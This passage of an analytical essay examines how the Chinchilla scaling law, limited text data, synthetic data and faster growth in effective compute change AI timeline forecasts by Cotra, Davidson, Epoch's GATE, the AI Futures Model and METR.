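A developer who has run out of text can still add parameters. The Chinchilla formula gives the minimum compute this would take, because it leaves out overfitting. The example below uses the constants re-estimated in 2024 and a supply of 300 trillion tokens.

Suppose the developer wants the performance of a compute-optimal run of 10³⁰ FLOP.

1. That run would have 1.1 × 10¹⁴ parameters and 1,460 trillion tokens, and its loss would be 0.0121 above the floor. (The new constants give about 13 tokens per parameter at this scale, so the token count is a little lower than in the first table.)
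2. With only 300 trillion tokens, the data term alone is 2,085 / (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.3658 = 0.0106.
3. The parameter term must fit into the remaining 0.0016, which takes 5.8 × 10¹⁵ parameters.
4. Training that model takes 6 × (5.8 × 10¹⁵) × (3 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 10³¹ FLOP.

The shortage of text makes the same performance about ten times as expensive. The penalty depends very strongly on the target:

| Compute with unlimited text (FLOP) | Tokens it would use | Compute with 300 trillion tokens (FLOP) | Increase |
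|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ | 480 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 9% |
| 2 × 10²⁹ | 670 trillion | 2.8 × 10²⁹ | 38% |
| 10³⁰ | 1,460 trillion | 10³¹ | 10-fold |
| 2 × 10³⁰ | 2,050 trillion | 6 × 10³³ | 3,000-fold |
| Above 2.2 × 10³⁰ | Above 2,100 trillion | None is enough | |

At 2.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, the data term alone accounts for the whole gap, so no model is large enough to make up for the limited data. This is 56 times the compute for which 300 trillion tokens would be optimal. Villalobos and colleagues got a similar result from their own calculation, in which enlarging the model can provide the equivalent of up to about two orders of magnitude of extra compute before progress levels off. Using the constants printed in 2022 lowers the ceiling from 2.2 × 10³⁰ to about 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

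The lower rows are optimistic. The model in the worked example has about 20 parameters for every token, and Bryant and Liu's overfitting term would probably give it a worse predicted performance than the Chinchilla formula does.

### Better text, generated text and reinforcement learning

Developers can also try to get more from each token. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured how much this had helped. They trained models using different combinations of a published training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer text cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

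Much of that gain came from better filtering, such as training a classifier to pick out the text that improves a model. Filtering does not add to the supply of text. Most of the collections were selected from the same web archive, Common Crawl, and Patel and Han describe them as drawing on a finite stock. They also expect filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to absorb mediocre text and would need dozens of passes through a small, clean collection. Their largest runs used about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute, so the 12-fold figure may not apply to the models in the forecasts.

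The supply of text written by other models is not limited in this way. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were already generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. By comparison, ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. The quality of model-written text is a problem, however, because models trained repeatedly on it tend to lose the variety of human text. Training on it has worked most clearly in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the answers.

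Epoch AI estimated how much compute it would take to generate good synthetic text for training a model with ten times the compute used for an existing one. If the existing model reasons step by step, it uses about ten times as much compute per answer, and its answers are about as good as those of a model trained with ten times the compute. Generating a full training set this way would take about as much compute as the training itself, doubling the total. Epoch called the estimate very speculative, and two years later Patel and Han still considered it an open question how far synthetic text can extend a dataset without harming the model.

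Not every developer depends on AI-generated text yet. According to the blog post *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft trained the model of that name on 30 trillion tokens of human-written text, a tenth of Epoch's estimate of the effective stock, and removed any AI-generated text it could detect. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that the model is competitive with models of similar size at science and coding.

Reinforcement learning avoids the shortage in another way, because the model produces its own attempts and learns from the ones that succeed. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. On this account, 18 months of improvement came entirely from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. Patel and Han likewise attribute many of the gains of the past two years to reinforcement learning.

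Pretraining data still affects how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues found in *Front-Loading Reasoning* that models that had seen examples of reasoning during pretraining kept an advantage after reinforcement learning. A developer also needs tasks with checkable answers, which are easier to find in programming than in most scientific research.

### A higher cost or a limit on feasibility

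The argument for a data limit is strongest for forecasts far above 10³⁰ FLOP. If a transformative model has to learn from public text, the corrected Direct Approach example could not be trained, because its 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP is above the ceiling and a larger model cannot make up for the missing text. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that human-written public text cannot sustain scaling beyond this decade.

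The shortage of data limits how far the Chinchilla law can raise Cotra's estimate. Training a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters on the whole stock of text would take 5.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The stock is 20 times as much data as the 2020 rule required for that model, but the 2022 rule requires 420 times as much as the 2020 rule. A forecaster who thinks the model needs the full amount must conclude that developers cannot train it on text. One who thinks 20 times is enough would raise the compute estimate by much less than the 2022 rule implies. The medium- and long-horizon anchors depend on experience of long tasks, and a count of web pages is a poor measure of how much of that experience is available, since it could be too high or too low.

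The opposing view is that developers will reach other limits before they run out of data. Epoch expects electricity and chip production to allow runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. In the table above, having only 300 trillion tokens raises the compute needed to match a run of that size by 38%, which is a small correction for these forecasts. Images and video might add another 400 trillion tokens, though it is uncertain how much they teach a model about language or reasoning. Villalobos and colleagues themselves expected developers to find new sources of data or ways to train models on less, because a shortage would justify far more investment in both.

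The evidence since 2024 favours this second view for the next few years. Developers have kept improving their models while the largest disclosed training sets remain around a tenth of the estimated stock, and much of the improvement has come from training that needs little new text. This evidence doesn't settle what happens above 10³⁰ FLOP, which depends mostly on synthetic data. If Epoch's estimate of the compute that synthetic data requires is right, developers could overcome a shortage that is insurmountable under the Chinchilla formula by only doubling their compute. But if synthetic text can't replace human text outside mathematics and programming, nobody could carry out the training runs in the highest forecasts at any price.

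## Forecasting models of 2023 to 2026 and the relative size of the revision

Most forecasting models since 2023 leave training data out and measure AI progress by effective compute. This is the physical compute of a training run multiplied by the gain from better methods since a base year. If methods have become ten times as efficient since 2020, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 10²⁷ effective FLOP. The ratio of tokens to parameters can affect such a forecast through the amount of effective compute the forecaster thinks is required and through the rate at which methods improve.

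### Davidson's takeoff model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimated the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. At each step, the model multiplies software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run, which determines the share of tasks AI can perform. Automation then speeds up research on chips and software and raises economic output, which pays for a larger run at the next step. Davidson's best guess is that AI can perform 20% of tasks at 10³² effective FLOP and all of them at 10³⁶.

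Davidson took the requirement from Cotra's 2020 report and adjusted its probability distribution, raising the requirement tenfold because automating every cognitive task is a higher bar than transformative AI, and lowering the probability of needing more compute than evolution from 10% to 4%. Neither change corrects for the Chinchilla law, which was more than a year old by then. The requirement therefore still depends on the 2020 data rule, including the low starting level that Finnveden replaced.

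Another part of the model does match the newer law. To estimate the distance between 20% and full automation, Davidson assumes, as the Chinchilla law implies, that a model ten times as large needs 100 times the training compute. Cotra's exponent of 0.8 gives 63 times. The choice of figure makes little difference, because this assumption is only one of several pieces of evidence for the distance, which Davidson puts anywhere between one and eight orders of magnitude.

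Davidson's results for other requirements show what a correction would do to the date:

| Compute to train AGI with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Distance from 20% to full automation (orders of magnitude) | Date from Cotra's method | Date from Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 3 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 4 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 6 | 2062 | 2050 |

Each order of magnitude added to the compute requirement delays the middle date by about two years, so Finnveden's increase of 2.5 orders of magnitude would move it from 2044 to about 2049. Raising the requirement alone would cause a somewhat longer delay. The table also widens the distance from 20% to full automation as the requirement rises, and this offsets part of the delay because weaker AI systems start speeding up research earlier.

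### GATE and the AI Futures Model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) includes a similar calculation in a model of the whole economy. A planner divides resources between consumption, chips, research and other investment, and the effective compute that results determines which tasks AI can automate. The link from compute to automation follows Cotra's approach, and users can set their own requirement for full automation. With median settings, the model predicts AGI in 2034.

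GATE's developers acknowledge that the model omits the availability and quality of data. A user who thinks a transformative model needs more data than Cotra assumed must therefore raise the compute requirement directly. The developers also acknowledge that GATE treats algorithmic progress as a single multiplier, although improvements can be worth more at some scales than at others. The saving from the Chinchilla law, for example, grows with compute.

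The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model's first milestone is an Automated Coder, which the group defines as AI that the leading AI developer would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using for coding. The group estimates the effective compute this requires without reference to the brain, by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people.

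This makes it a fixed-performance estimate that uses a benchmark instead of a loss. The token-to-parameter ratio does not affect the requirement, and a better ratio only helps developers reach it sooner. The model has no separate input for data and in effect assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. One of its developers moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because data might become a bottleneck. The group's 2026 update moved its forecasts slightly earlier.

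METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, presents a simplified version of the model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The paper names two main uncertainties: how to measure algorithmic progress, and how effective compute translates into automation of real tasks. METR expects software efficiency to improve between 1,000-fold and 100-million-fold by 2035, a range of five orders of magnitude, which is twice as many as Finnveden's correction.

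### The error in the growth rate

The largest known error in Cotra's forecast was the growth rate of effective compute. In a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared Cotra's and Davidson's rates with newer figures from Epoch. He took the comparison from John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model.

| Yearly growth | Forecast | Newer figures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
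| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 2.8 follows from the other two forecast figures. The newer rate for physical compute is lower than the fivefold growth Epoch has measured, possibly because the comparison also uses projections of what companies plan to build.

On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall in effective compute. Cotra had warned that she had researched this part of the forecast least. Her main source was a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for a transformative model, partly because researchers can't directly optimise a task that no model can yet do.

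That adjustment explains only about a third of the error in the estimate of algorithmic progress. A halving every 16 months is a 1.7-fold gain a year, still well below threefold. Astral Codex Ten attributes the rest to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet had become easy, and later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

Cotra also capped total algorithmic progress, at a factor of 1,000 for the medium-horizon anchor. At threefold progress a year, developers would reach that cap in a little over six years, so correcting only the yearly rate would make the model's algorithmic progress stop in about 2026.

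The retrospective quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who criticized Cotra for using single values for algorithmic progress and the fall in compute prices, instead of probability distributions that would have allowed for error. This helps explain why the error had such a large effect. By contrast, Cotra's distribution for the data requirement was already wide enough to allow for a result like the Chinchilla law.

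Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 once Crox enters the newer growth rates. However, Crox had also lowered the compute requirement. He judged that the best systems of late 2024, at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could automate roughly 2.5% of AI research tasks. He then extended Davidson's curve from that point and got a requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP for full automation, instead of 10³⁶.

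| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The 2030 figure is Crox's average over a central, a fast and a slow scenario. By his numbers, the requirement mattered at least as much as the growth rate, so the retrospective overstates the role of growth. The weak point is the 2.5%, a judgement based on a few benchmarks and interviews. Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable.

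### The Chinchilla revision in years

The two growth rates can be used to compare the Chinchilla revision with the growth error. Effective compute gains 0.56 orders of magnitude a year at 3.6-fold growth and 1.03 at 10.7-fold. None of the forecasters published the conversions below, which assume constant growth.

| Revision | Change in requirement | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
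|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's anchors, exponent only (Hilton) | 10-fold increase | 1.8 later | 1.0 later |
| Cotra's anchors, starting from GPT-3's actual data | 55-fold increase | 3.1 later | 1.7 later |
| Cotra's anchors, exponent and level (Finnveden) | 2.5 orders of magnitude up | 4.5 later | 2.4 later |
| Same performance at PaLM's scale | 4-fold saving | 1.1 earlier | 0.6 earlier |
| Direct Approach, corrected constants | 190-fold reduction | 4.1 earlier | 2.2 earlier |

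The faster compute grows, the fewer years a given revision to the compute requirement moves the forecast. In 2022, forecasters still expected something like the slower rate, and they disagreed about whether the Chinchilla update moved the date later or earlier. At that rate, the disputed range ran from 4.5 years later to 1.1 years earlier, a gap of more than five years. At the faster rate, the same gap is three years.

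The growth error itself can be measured in the same way. GPT-3 used 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and Cotra's medium-horizon anchor had a median of 3 × 10³⁴, or about 10³⁷ with Finnveden's correction. At a constant rate of growth, effective compute would reach these levels in the following years:

| Requirement | 3.6-fold growth | 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, 2020 data rule | 2040 | 2031 |
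| 10³⁷ FLOP, 2022 data rule | 2044 | 2033 |

Changing the growth rate moves the date by 9 to 11 years, while changing the data rule moves it by 2.4 to 4.5 years. The data rule would have had to raise the compute requirement by more than nine orders of magnitude to cancel out the faster growth and bring the date back to 2040.

These dates come from a simpler calculation than Cotra's forecast, whose median was about 2050 because spending could not keep growing at its early rate. A slowdown would lengthen the delay caused by the data rule. If effective compute grew only 3.6-fold a year after 2030, for example because companies could no longer raise their budgets so quickly, most of the extra 2.5 orders of magnitude would have to come from the slower period, and the delay would again be close to 4.5 years.

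Davidson's model includes another trade-off of similar size, in which a model can often make up for less training by spending more computation on each problem. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best improved performance as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson thinks this trade-off could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude. Including it brings the best-guess date forward by about five years, which would offset most or all of the delay from Finnveden's correction.

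### Counting the saving only once

Measured algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI puts at about threefold a year, already includes the fourfold saving from the Chinchilla law. If a forecaster starts with the compute requirement for 2020 algorithms and applies three years of this progress, the requirement falls 27-fold. If the Chinchilla law contributed a factor of four, all other improvements together contributed a factor of 6.75, or 1.9-fold a year. A forecaster who divides the requirement by four for the Chinchilla law and then by 27 for algorithmic progress counts the saving twice. This reduces the requirement 108-fold and, at 10.7-fold growth a year, makes the forecast date about seven months too early.

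The same mistake is possible when the law raises the requirement. Finnveden's corrected estimate describes a brain-sized model trained at the 2022 ratio from the start, so switching to that ratio cannot reduce the compute needed. Combining this estimate with a measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore requires first removing the fourfold saving from the measured progress. In the table above, this would make the 2033 date about seven months later.

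Davidson defines "2020 algorithms" as what experts of 2020 could do after two to five years of experimenting with the larger amount of compute. This definition makes it harder to decide whether the Chinchilla gain belongs in the requirement or in algorithmic progress. Hoffmann and colleagues published their law two years after the Kaplan paper, so experts with that much time and compute might well have found it too. If so, the requirement should already assume the better ratio of data to parameters, and algorithmic progress should count only later improvements. But the number Davidson used came from a report that assumed the older ratio.

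### Current models and the brain-sized parameter count

Finnveden's correction raises the compute requirement only if a transformative model needs about as many parameters as Cotra estimated, 3 × 10¹⁴. Leading developers rarely publish the size of their models, but training compute limits how large they can be.

Epoch AI identifies Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and projects that there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 2 trillion parameters, about 150 times fewer than Cotra's median. At 100 tokens per parameter, the model would have 0.9 trillion parameters. Both figures would be lower if some of the compute went to reinforcement learning.

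Training a brain-sized model with the same compute would be a very strange choice today, because the model could process only 280 billion tokens, fewer than GPT-3 did. Ten times the compute would raise the compute-optimal size only to 6.5 trillion parameters.

A mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion active parameters and the same proportions as Trinity Large would come closer to Cotra's median, with about 60 trillion parameters in total, or a fifth as many. But Cotra derived the parameter count from the amount of computation in the brain, and the gap in computation is larger. Such a model uses about 10¹³ FLOP to process three tokens, the amount of text in one subjective second. This is about a hundredth of Carlsmith's estimate for the brain and a thousandth of the figure Cotra used.

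Models far smaller than the brain can still do a lot of skilled work. Astral Codex Ten noted in February 2026 that they could do most tasks that take a person seconds, were improving on tasks that take hours, and were about to manage tasks that take a full day. They now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A brain-sized network does not seem necessary, at least for software engineering.

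Crox lowered the compute requirement to 2 × 10³² FLOP because current systems were already more useful than Davidson's curve implied. Their usefulness is also evidence against raising the requirement. Adding 2.5 orders of magnitude to Davidson's original 10³⁶ FLOP would raise it to more than a million times Crox's figure.

A defender of the brain comparison can reply that these models are not yet transformative, and that the abilities they lack may require a large network. One candidate is the ability to learn a new job from little experience, as people do. Day-long software tasks are a weak test of this ability because developers can train a model on enormous numbers of similar tasks.

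Cotra's horizon length applies to each data point in training, so it also differs from the length of these tasks. A model could learn to complete a day's work from feedback on much shorter steps. Its success would then be evidence against the long training horizons in Cotra's estimate as well as against the parameter count. Moving from one neural-network anchor to the next changes the compute requirement by more than the Chinchilla law does.
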